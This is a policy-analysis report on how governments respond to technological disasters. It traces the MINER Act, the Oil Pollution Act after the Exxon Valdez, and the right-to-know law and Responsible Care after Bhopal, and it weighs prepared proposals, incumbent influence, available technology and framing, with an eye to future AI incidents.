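# Policy after technological disasters: what decides the response, and what it suggests about AI incidents

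## What counts as a technological disaster, and what governments can do after one

A technological disaster is sudden, large harm from the failure of a system that people built and run, such as a reactor, a mine, an aircraft or an oil well. Governments have responded by passing laws, reorganising agencies or accepting promises from industry, and have sometimes done almost nothing. The size of the harm is a poor predictor of the response.

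Congress responded differently to two explosions in West Virginia coal mines. On January 2, 2006, an explosion at the Sago mine killed twelve miners. Two smaller disasters that year killed seven more, and MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, describes all three as pivotal in the passage of the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response (MINER) Act, which became law on June 15. The act was the first major amendment to federal mine safety law since 1977, according to *Coal Mine Safety* (Rappaport, 2006). It required every mine to have an emergency plan, more oxygen and better rescue teams, and it raised penalties. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, the worst American mine disaster in forty years. President Obama and members of Congress promised reform, but Congress still had not passed it three years later, according to *Mine safety reform stalled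 three years after deadly blast* (KTOO, 2013).

People who followed the second case closely gave different reasons. J. Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA who led an independent investigation of the explosion, blamed unfinished inquiries and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began fifteen days later. He said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Six questions for J. Davitt McAteer* that the spill had taken the mine's place on the legislative agenda. The Huffington Post, as relayed in SEJ's *West Virginia mine disaster one year later safety overhaul stalled* (2011), blamed inattention, heavy lobbying by the industry, and the miners' lack of political clout. The industry had supported legislation in 2006, when Bush (2006), in *Remarks on Signing the MINER Act*, thanked Congress for a bill that had strong support from both mine workers and mining companies.

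### The edges of the term, and the four main cases

The *Definition* of a hazard from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) classes earthquakes and cyclones as natural hazards, and dam failures, transport accidents, factory explosions and chemical spills as technological ones. It also counts industrial pollution and toxic waste as technological hazards, but these cause harm slowly, so they are not disasters in the sense used here. UNDRR's *Words into Action guideline* uses the term "Natech" for a technological accident set off by a natural hazard, such as the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, which followed an earthquake and tsunami.

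The case for counting a financial collapse as a technological disaster, alongside reactor and aircraft accidents, rests on how the failure spreads. In *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, Palmer and Maher (2010) applied a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed for hazardous technologies. Perrow calls a system complex when its parts interact in ways its operators do not foresee, and tightly coupled when one failure reaches the next part before anyone can step in. Palmer and Maher argued that American mortgage finance had both properties, so a single component failure, unusually high defaults, ran out of control.

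Perrow himself disagreed in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010). He granted the complexity and the coupling but held that they only made deception easier and its consequences wider. He thought the cause was that people in key positions knowingly exposed their firms, their clients and the public to great risks. This limits the comparison, because knowing misconduct invites prosecution rather than the redesign that a design fault would. Even so, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in their *Introduction* to a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, point out that the events of 2008, 2010 and 2011 all brought criticism of regulatory systems that were supposed to prevent them. For a study of policy, that similarity matters more than whether the disaster was physical.

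Four cases recur in this report. On March 28, 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted, and the plant released small amounts of radiation with no detectable effect on health. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply of water. In the autumn of 2008, a panic froze credit across the world and brought on the worst global recession since the 1930s. More borrowers had defaulted on American home loans than lenders and investors had allowed for, and the losses spread through heavily indebted financial firms. On April 20, 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started a three-month spill of nearly five million barrels of oil. Cement in the well had failed to hold back oil and gas, and the blowout preventer, a stack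 of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic control function, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

### The range of responses

Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, listed kinds of policy response to a crisis, among them changes of personnel, disclosure rules, stricter standards, heavier penalties, reorganised institutions and money for research. A slightly different division suits the cases here:

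- Inquiry: state and federal agencies investigated the Upper Big Branch explosion and reported on its causes.
- New law: after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress in 1962 required drug makers to prove that a medicine works before they sell it.
- Tighter rule under an existing law: after a cargo-hold fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996, the US aviation regulator required fire detection and suppression in holds of that type.
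- Reorganised agency: after the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, Britain moved offshore safety from its energy ministry to its workplace safety regulator.
- Compensation or liability: Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement with the Indian government over the gas leak at Bhopal.
- Industry self-regulation, meaning standards and inspections that an industry runs for itself: American chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, also in the wake of Bhopal.
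- Ban or moratorium: within days of the Fukushima accident Germany took its oldest reactors offline for three months.
- No change: Congress left the mine safety statute as it was after Upper Big Branch.

Governments respond to most large disasters with several of these measures at once, though some can be hollow. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, distinguishes "significant" change from "cosmetic" change, which gives an appearance of action but leaves practice alone. Large reforms can also happen without a crisis, and Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, cite the American acid rain programme of 1990 as an example. They acknowledge that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, so their volume is good evidence of how governments respond but not of how often they do.

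"Response" can also mean any of four things, which don't always happen together. An issue can reach the agenda, meaning that officials seriously consider it. Officials can make a decision, meaning that they formally adopt a law or rule. An agency can enforce that decision, and the decision can make people safer.

The mine cases show several of the gaps. Upper Big Branch reached the agenda and produced a bill, but the bill failed in December 2010. Sago produced a decision, but the Center for Public Integrity noted that government auditors later found MSHA slow to carry it out. Enforcement can also change without a decision on the statute. A year after Upper Big Branch, Rahall (2011), who represented West Virginia in the House, told his colleagues that enforcement had toughened and that Congress had put more money into pursuing repeat violators.

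Effect on safety is the hardest of the four to judge. In August 2007, fourteen months after the MINER Act became law, a collapse at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah killed six miners, and three rescuers died trying to reach them. This does not show that the Act failed, because one accident is little evidence of a trend and much of the Act concerned survival and rescue. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) warn against the opposite mistake of treating a new law as proof that a government has learned something, because many post-disaster laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

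### How a disaster can turn into a policy

Political scientists call an event that abruptly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon described the idea loosely in 1984, and *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) gave it a definition that researchers could apply case by case. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must cause harm, or reveal possible future harm, to a definable place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time, so that officials and firms have no head start in preparing their account.

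Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether a given event will change the agenda. The definition excludes some crises. DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against it and found that the pandemic was harmful and rare but neither sudden nor local, and that officials knew of it before the public did. The 2008 financial crisis also fits poorly, because mortgage lenders had been failing since 2007 and the losses fell almost everywhere.

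Kingdon's larger theory explains why attention alone is not enough. He described three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another.

The first is problems. Officials could attend to many problems but give serious attention to only a few. A statistic, a complaint about an existing programme or a focusing event can draw their attention to one.

The second is proposals. Specialists in agencies, legislatures, universities and interest groups circulate ideas and revise them over years. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) lists the tests that Kingdon thought an idea must pass to survive: whether it would work, whether its cost is tolerable, whether specialists and the public would accept it, and whether elected officials might be receptive. Because attention shifts much faster than proposals develop, a proposal usually has to exist before the problem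 it will be used to solve becomes urgent.

The third is politics: elections, the balance of parties, pressure from organised interests, and what politicians take the public mood to be.

A policy window is a short period when the three coincide and large change is possible. Most windows close before anyone has used them. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that works to join a favoured proposal to a problem while the window is open. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues add in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that such people take a personal, political or financial risk for the idea and assemble a team behind it.

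In an invented country with forty chairlifts, an engineer in the transport ministry has spent six years circulating a draft rule that would require a second brake. Resort owners object to the cost, so she narrows it to the older lifts, but the ministry still doesn't adopt it. Then a lift with one brake rolls backwards and kills nine skiers (problems). Her draft is already costed and narrowed (proposals). The government has just lost a by-election in the mountains and wants to be seen to act (politics). She takes the draft to the minister that week, and the rule is in force by the next season. Without the draft, the ministry would have commissioned a study, and by the time it was finished fourteen months later, parliament would have been busy with a flood.

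Kingdon mainly explained how issues get onto the agenda, and later scholars have extended his framework to decisions. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes one revision that divides the policy window into an agenda window and a decision window. In the agenda window, backers link a proposal to a problem. In the decision window, they must still get past vetoes and find enough votes among the parties, which the backers of the Upper Big Branch bill failed to do.

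### Four views, and how to tell them apart

Researchers and practitioners who ask what settles the content of a response tend to stress one of four things.

The first view is that the government adopts whatever proposal somebody had already prepared in usable form. The second is that the incumbents, meaning the firms, trade bodies and agencies that already ran or regulated the activity, steer the response or stop it. The third is that rules follow the available technology, so a government requires a device, substitute or method once someone has developed it enough for a rule to require it. The fourth is that the response depends on framing, meaning the prevailing account of what went wrong, who or what caused it, and therefore what kind of remedy fits.

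Framing is the least tangible of these, and Upper Big Branch is again an example. The chairman of Massey Energy, which owned the mine, called the explosion a "natural disaster", a description that leaves little for a legislature to correct. According to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Scott Statement on 8th Anniversary of the Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion*, five investigations all concluded that the operator had violated multiple safety standards and that key controls, such as water sprays, were disabled.

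Each view implies things that a researcher could look for in the record.

| What decides the response | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared proposals | The main provisions appear in a bill, rule or plan dated before the disaster | Officials wrote the main provisions from scratch afterwards, or passed over a ready draft |
| Incumbents | Industry or agency staff drafted the text, or the provisions they opposed dropped out | The measure passed against their united opposition with its costly parts intact |
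| Available technology | The rule requires a device that already worked, and similar hazards without a fix stayed unregulated | The rule demanded something nobody could yet build, or left out a device that worked |
| Framing | The remedy changed when the accepted cause changed, with drafts and devices much the same | Officials chose the remedy before any account prevailed, or it does not address the accepted cause |

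The views can all be partly true of one case. A trade body may own the only draft, a working device makes a draft feasible (one of Kingdon's tests), and an agreed account of the cause may favor one draft over others. It is therefore often more useful to ask which factor was scarce. In June 2006, as Rappaport noted, some members of Congress were already calling the MINER Act a "first step" and proposing further measures, including lower dust limits and underground refuges. Ideas for another law were therefore in circulation nearly four years before Upper Big Branch, but they were not enough. Industry support in 2006 and industry lobbying in 2010 fit the second view better. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies that supported the act at its signing may have either shaped the bill or given in to it, and telling which would require the drafts, with names and dates.

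Dates are the easiest of these observations to check and the easiest to read too much into, because after almost any disaster a diligent searcher can find an earlier document that resembles the eventual law. An early date is stronger evidence when the searcher has also looked for other drafts available at the time and can explain why officials did not use them.

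## The view that proposals drafted beforehand decide the response

The best-known statement of this view comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, he argued that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

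Kingdon reached a similar view by interviewing people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He found that advocates often have a solution first and then watch for a problem that would justify it. Supporters of federal money for urban mass transit, for example, presented much the same proposal as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

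Legislatures also have a practical reason to use proposals drafted beforehand. A usable law has to define whom it covers, name an agency to enforce it, set amounts of money, fit with existing statutes and keep the support of a majority. Few legislatures can write one from scratch in the weeks after a disaster. Surminski and her co-authors found a similar effect in New York City after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, though Sandy was a natural hazard rather than a technological one. The demand for immediate action pushed officials towards plans and resources that were ready to use, and narrowed the options they considered.

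Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A policy window lasts only a short time.
2. Drafting a measure that would work, and that enough legislators would vote for, takes longer than that.
3. Officials who want to act in time must therefore take up something that already exists.
4. So the proposals in existence when the disaster strikes decide what the response contains.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. If three drafts exist, the third step implies that officials will use one of them, but not which one. A cautious holder of the view would say only that existing drafts limit the choice.

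### The Exxon Valdez and a bill that was already fourteen years old

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil, then the largest spill in American history. Unusually for a disaster, a relevant bill was already before Congress. According to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina had introduced H.R. 1465, a bill about who pays for oil spills, eight days before the spill. A much enlarged H.R. 1465 became the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

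Jones (1989), in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, traced the proposal to a draft that the executive branch sent to Congress in July 1975. The version his committee approved in 1976 would have set up a $200 million fund, paid for by a fee on each barrel of oil. The fund would compensate people when a spill cost more than the spiller's liability limit or when nobody could identify the spiller. The committee approved some version in every later Congress. The House passed a version in five of those Congresses, and the Senate passed its own version twice.

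These bills failed mainly because of preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter. Several coastal states had their own spill funds and liability laws, some of them stricter than anything Congress was considering. The House bills would have replaced these with one national system. Jones, who favoured preemption, argued that a single set of rules would be more predictable for spillers, insurers and victims. Opponents objected that a national limit would reduce what a state could make a spiller pay.

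The two chambers came closest to agreement in 1986. The House offered to let states keep their funds, and the Senate passed a bill by George Mitchell of Maine that preempted no state law and set no limit on the liability of ships. Negotiators failed to agree before Congress adjourned. Through an accident of the budget process, Congress had meanwhile enacted a tax to pay for the proposed federal fund. The tax would take effect only if a later law created the fund.

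The preemption dispute continued for months after the spill. In June 1989, three months after the grounding, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 for his amendment preempting state liability laws. Two days later a tanker spilled oil off Rhode Island, and the next day ships spilled more in the Delaware River and near Houston. In August the Senate passed a bill that left state laws alone. On November 8 the full House overturned the committee's position by 279 votes to 143. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributed the result to the damage in Alaska and the Bush administration's new emphasis on the environment, which appeared to have weakened the oil industry's influence in Congress.

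The industry had some success. The House had also voted, 213 to 207, to remove the liability limit whenever a spiller had been negligent. It reversed that vote the next day, so that only gross negligence or wilful misconduct would remove the limit (League of Conservation Voters, *Oil Spill Liability / Liability Standards II*, 1989).

House and Senate negotiators then took until the following summer to merge their bills. Oil lobbyists had expected the delay to help them, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, but more accidents happened during it instead. The negotiators kept the states' powers and declined to join two international liability agreements because these would have preempted stricter American laws. The Senate approved the result 99 to 0 on August 2, 1990, the House approved it 360 to 0 the next day, and President Bush signed it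 on August 18.

*The role of Bhopal, Chernobyl, Exxon Valdez, Love Canal*, a statistical study of congressional votes after five environmental disasters, gives some reason to doubt that outrage converted the opponents. It found that representatives were on average less likely to vote for the bills tied to those disasters, with liberal members from the Northeast the most likely to become more supportive. An average over five disasters can't settle what happened in any one of them, but it suggests looking at which bills reached a vote as well as at who changed their mind.

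### Which clauses were old and which were new

The Act combined long-standing proposals with provisions that the liability bills had never contained.

| Subject | Before the spill | In the 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | In the House bills since 1976; a tax for it on the books since 1986 | A $1 billion fund, supported by five cents a barrel |
| Limit on a tanker's liability | $150 per gross ton in existing law | $1,200 per gross ton, with exceptions for serious fault |
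| State liability laws | Preempted in House bills, preserved in Mitchell's 1986 bill | Preserved |
| Tanker design | A separate 1975 Senate bill on double bottoms | Double hulls |
| Spill response | A national plan, required since 1970 | Worst-case plans from owners as well; federal direction of major cleanups |
| Prince William Sound | No place in the liability bills | Tug escorts, better ship tracking and a light at Bligh Reef |

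A gross ton is a measure of a ship's volume, so larger ships have higher liability limits. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. The U.S. Congress' *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990) removes the limit if the spiller was grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broke a federal safety, construction or operating regulation.

Some of the Act's clauses must have been written after the grounding. One banned tankers from Prince William Sound if they had spilled more than a million gallons after March 22, 1989, two days before the accident. The Act also ordered drug testing for mariners and gave the Coast Guard access to their driving records, according to the summary in Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 671*.

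The double-hull rule is harder to classify as a proposal drafted beforehand. A double hull has a second steel layer inside the first, along the bottom and sides, so a grounding or collision must break through both to reach the oil. In January 1975 Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill requiring double bottoms, though not double sides, on large new American-flag tankers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers* (1975). The idea was as old as the liability bills but had not been part of them. Negotiators were still disputing it in the last months of negotiation. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Views on Double Hulls*, reported that the House bill would mandate double hulls while the Senate bill asked only for a study. By June senators among the negotiators also wanted a requirement, and the administration had come to support one.

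The final rule applied to foreign ships as well as American ones. New tankers and barges of at least 5,000 gross tons had to have double hulls. Existing single-hulled vessels would leave American waters in stages between 1995 and 2010. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) describes two exceptions. Ships with a double bottom or double sides could continue until as late as 2015, depending on their age, and single-hulled tankers could unload offshore until 2015, at a deepwater port or in designated areas. International rules later required double hulls or an equivalent on large tankers ordered after July 1993. Only 4 percent of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1990, and the National Academies' *Executive Summary* projected that nearly all would have them by about 2020.

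### Objections and replies

Magnuson's bill resembles the 1990 rule, but that alone doesn't show that anyone in 1990 worked from his text. Critics can discount the resemblance because almost any law resembles some earlier proposal.

A defender can answer by looking for details that two drafters would be unlikely to invent separately. Mitchell's 1986 bill let a state draw $250,000 from the fund immediately to begin a cleanup. The 1987 House bill set the figure at $100,000, but the Act set it at $250,000. Mitchell introduced a new liability bill eleven days after the spill, and the Senate later incorporated it into H.R. 1465, so his figure could have reached the final text that way. This is decent evidence that this one clause came from his 1986 bill.

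A more serious problem for this view is that drafts existed long before the Exxon Valdez spill. In December 1976 the Argo Merchant grounded near Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil, not much less than the Exxon Valdez. The Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and a Mexican well that began leaking in 1979 spilled even more. Jones's committee had a bill ready each time, but no comprehensive law followed. Since drafts were available in both 1976 and 1989, they cannot explain why Congress acted only after the Exxon Valdez.

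Defenders of this view usually reply that it only explains what a response contains, and that other causes decide its timing. That is fair, but it makes the view less useful to a reformer deciding whether a draft is worth writing.

Even as an account of content, the view fits poorly with what happened in 1980, when Congress passed over a more thoroughly prepared proposal for one that matched the disaster in the news. Jones's committee thought its oil bill was ready and that a similar scheme for hazardous waste needed more study. Then Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around a chemical dump, became a national scandal. Congress passed the hazardous waste law and dropped the oil provisions that the House had attached to it. The new law also took over the nickname "Superfund", which the backers of the oil bill had used first.

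Another worry is that officials may attach a ready solution to a problem it does not fit. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen gave the classic account in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which used universities as its main example. They described organisations whose members have unclear goals, only partly understand how the organisation works, and vary in how much time they give to decisions. Problems, solutions and participants arrive more or less independently, and each occasion for a decision is like a can into which participants throw problems and solutions. The outcome depends heavily on which ones are present at the time, so a solution can become attached to a problem because the two arrived together, whether or not it solves the problem. Kingdon built his theory of separate streams on this model.

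One example is the moratorium on offshore drilling in North Carolina in the Oil Pollution Act. Jones had tried and failed to add the state's coast to other drilling bans. He put the moratorium into the oil spill bill in the last hours before it passed, according to *Great Expectations* (Wallenberg, 1991). President Bush complained at the signing that it was unrelated.

A more serious question is whether the compensation fund, the oldest part of the bill, addressed what went wrong in Prince William Sound. The fund was meant to protect victims when a spiller could not pay, could not be found or had reached a legal limit. The most obvious failures there were that a ship had hit a charted reef and that the response had been inadequate. By the summer of 1989 Exxon had spent more than $200 million on the cleanup without drawing on an existing fund for Alaskan pipeline oil, which held nearly $250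 million.

Defenders can reply that Congress added what was missing. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* cites a Coast Guard report estimating that a double hull could have cut the spill by up to 60 percent. Congress chose the design before the fullest comparison was available. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991) reports that a National Research Council study published in March 1991 examined 17 designs and found none superior in every kind of accident. The study ranked double hulls among the best value for money, so Congress chose reasonably well, though perhaps with some luck.

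If officials adopt a draft that does not suit the problem, its availability becomes a more plausible explanation for their choice, so poor fit does not count against the claim that preparation decides the response. The garbage-can objection is instead a reason not to assume that having many drafts ready is enough to produce good policy.

The strongest objection is that preparation does not explain which of several drafts wins. In 1989, Congress had two finished proposals on preemption, each developed over years. The House committee adopted one and the full House adopted the other. Because the two were about equally ready, the politics of that autumn must explain the outcome. A defender can therefore keep only the cautious version of the view, in which drafts set the options and something else determines which one is chosen.

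### Telling a cause from a predecessor

Preparation caused an outcome if, without the earlier draft, officials would have adopted something different or nothing at all. Nobody can rerun 1989 without Jones's and Mitchell's bills, but some observations would help:

- Distinctive wording or figures pass from the draft into the law, and memos or drafting records show staff working from it.
- Within one law, the clauses with earlier drafts advance while equally popular clauses without them fall away or shrink into studies.
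- After comparable disasters, governments that had a draft adopt the measure more often than governments that did not.
- Officials explain that they passed over a popular remedy because nobody had written it in usable form.

If the draft merely preceded the outcome, the record should instead show officials reaching the same provision by another route, such as copying a neighbouring state, or clauses written from scratch doing just as well as old ones.

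The Oil Pollution Act gives the view only modest support on the second of these tests. Its liability provisions cleared committee within three months of the spill, which would have been difficult without fourteen years of earlier bills. But the provisions for Prince William Sound had no such history, and they became law on the same day as the liability provisions. Congress took almost seventeen months to pass the Act, long enough to write much that had not existed in March 1989, so the premise about lack of time is weak here. It should hold better for laws passed in weeks. The same tests apply to the consumer finance agency and the Volcker rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and to AI bills drafted before July 2026.

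## The view that the existing industry and its regulators decide the response

Congress had two finished proposals on state oil spill laws in 1989, so having a proposal ready doesn't explain which one it chose. Some people think incumbents (the firms, trade bodies and agencies already in charge) usually make that choice, by backing one draft over another, getting the costly parts removed, or persuading legislators that no law is needed. But the House voted against the oil industry's interests on state laws, so incumbents don't always win, and anyone who holds this view needs to explain when they do.

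The usual starting point for this view is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and benefit from how it operates. Only the state can compel people, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. He tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the country, states set stricter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best. They set looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, so the railways evidently had to contend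 with farmers as another organised group.

Stigler argues that voters rarely stop this because they cannot vote on each measure separately and instead elect representatives with wide discretion. Oil refiners have strong reason to study a measure like oil import quotas, but voters have little, even though he estimated that the quotas cost the country at least $5 billion a year.

Other writers call this regulatory capture, meaning that a law or agency serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argued that he overclaimed. A milder version of the theory fits disasters better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can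 improve public health and still favour large firms, because they bear its costs more easily. One of his examples is the requirement that drug makers prove a medicine safe and effective, part of which Congress added after thalidomide. Evidence that large firms benefited from such a law therefore does not establish that they steered it.

### How incumbents can steer a response

After an accident, investigators need design records, test results and people who can interpret them. Most of these are at the firm whose system failed, so a firm that wants a mild remedy can share the information that helps its case and not mention the rest.

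*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, describes two industries that concealed or contradicted their own evidence while policy was still open to change. Neither case began with a sudden disaster. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking might be hazardous, which the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980, six months after a Stanford engineer told its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth, the institute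 published a booklet that played down the risk. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use industry expertise but have outsiders verify it. They add that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

Incumbents can also offer to regulate themselves before anyone has written a law. The offer gives undecided legislators a reason to wait, and self-regulation may be better than a law if the industry understands the hazard and intends to keep its promises. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes avoiding costly government intervention as a common motive for self-regulation. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that citizens and officials already thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

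Incumbents also have the advantage of staying involved after the public has lost interest. A statute usually leaves details to an agency, which proposes a rule, takes comments and publishes a final text, often years later. Trade associations employ people to work on these rules, and American banks kept lobbying over the Dodd-Frank rules long after the law had passed. Scholars disagree about how much the process favors industry. *Rulemaking in the Shade* quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry.

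Regulatory agencies also have existing positions to protect. Officials who approved a design may have to admit a mistake if they support a new rule. They may also know the technology less well than the manufacturer, which is one reason the American aviation regulator lets aircraft makers' employees certify parts of their own designs. But an agency may also favour stricter rules, since these tend to bring it money and authority. It can be expected to resist most strongly when a reform would transfer its duties to another body, as happened to Britain's energy ministry after Piper Alpha. Agency self-interest is therefore a better guide to who will enforce a reform than to how strict the reform will be.

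### Why public attention should weaken incumbents

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, which he attributed more to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. They succeeded under what he called quiet politics, where the issues are technical and few voters follow them. In the last chapter, he concludes that business power falls as public attention to an issue rises. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull subject until the energy company Enron collapsed, after which quiet lobbying lost most of its effect.

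Disasters raise public attention abruptly. If Culpepper is right, incumbents should be weakest in the months after a disaster and recover as coverage fades, so they should lose more often on the statute than on the later rules that carry it out.

Public attention doesn't always hurt incumbents, though. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) reviews newer cases. Large British banks stopped acting together once they knew that the government would impose structural reforms after the 2008 crisis, and each fought for its own business. Swiss business associations, by contrast, stayed united and helped to defeat an inheritance tax in a popular vote by claiming it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* argues that people create an issue's prominence, so it isn't fixed. If so, incumbents can try to lower attention instead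 of just waiting for it to fall.

Some incumbents want regulation. A firm whose customers have become afraid may want a government inspector to vouch for it, and a firm that already meets a standard gains when its rivals must pay to meet it too. A former deputy head of the EPA said in a Cato Institute article (1996) that attempts to gain an advantage by manipulating regulation were becoming more frequent. Industry support for a law is therefore poor evidence that the law is weak.

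### Bhopal and the right-to-know law

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, with many thousands more injured. Union Carbide's chairman called the leak an issue for the whole industry. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from someone else's accident.

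Congress was already working to renew Superfund, the hazardous waste law of 1980, and the House bill included a duty to tell the public about some 400 extremely toxic chemicals. In December 1985 Representatives Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski proposed that firms also report routine emissions that could cause cancer or other long-term harm. The amendment passed 212 to 211, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. The League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund* (1985) linked the amendment to the public outcry over Bhopal. Westword's *Informed Decisions* reports that the chemical industry and the Reagan administration both lobbied heavily against the legislation.

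Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act on October 17, 1986. Among other things, it created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that individual plants release. Beierle, in *Environmental Information Disclosure*, calls the register a "low-profile provision". Congress wrote deadlines into the law to prevent delay. According to Hamilton's *Regulation through Revelation* (2005), the EPA's reporting form was due by June 1, 1987, and firms' first reports, covering 1987 emissions, were due by July 1, 1988. The EPA's *Original TRI Regulations* dates the final rule and form to 1988, at least seven months late.

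The register has lasted, with nearly 21,000 facilities reporting on more than 760 chemicals, according to the EPA (2021). But under President George W. Bush the agency let firms file a shorter, less informative form for some releases of up to 2,000 pounds. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that opposed the change, blamed it on pressure from industry-backed groups.

This sequence fits Culpepper's theory fairly well. The industry lost on the statute while people remembered Bhopal, and it made some gains on the rules about two decades later. The margin in 1985 is a reason for caution, however, because the amendment's opponents came within one vote of blocking it a year after the deadliest industrial accident on record.

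### What Responsible Care changed

In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output, ratified their own programme, Responsible Care. The programme came after the law, so it cannot have been an attempt to prevent that law, though it may have discouraged other laws. The industry was also worried about public opinion. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

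The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices required firms to keep reducing waste, for instance, but did not say by how much. Each firm assessed itself every year, and no outsider had to check the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no firm for falling short in the programme's first decade.

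In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared pollution by members and non-members, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the register created by the law the industry had lobbied against. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

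A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was one divided by the number of pounds that a firm may spill before it must report an emergency. A chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counted 5,000 times as much as one with a 5,000-pound threshold. For each sector and year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by the difference:

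relative emissions = weighted emissions − expected emissions for that size and sector

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than its peers. A firm counted as improving if the average score of its plants, weighted by their size, fell from one year to the next.

Firms that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than their peers. In the simpler analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method has limited power here because it estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that the programme slowed it. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a company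 could truthfully advertise large reductions that Responsible Care had not caused.

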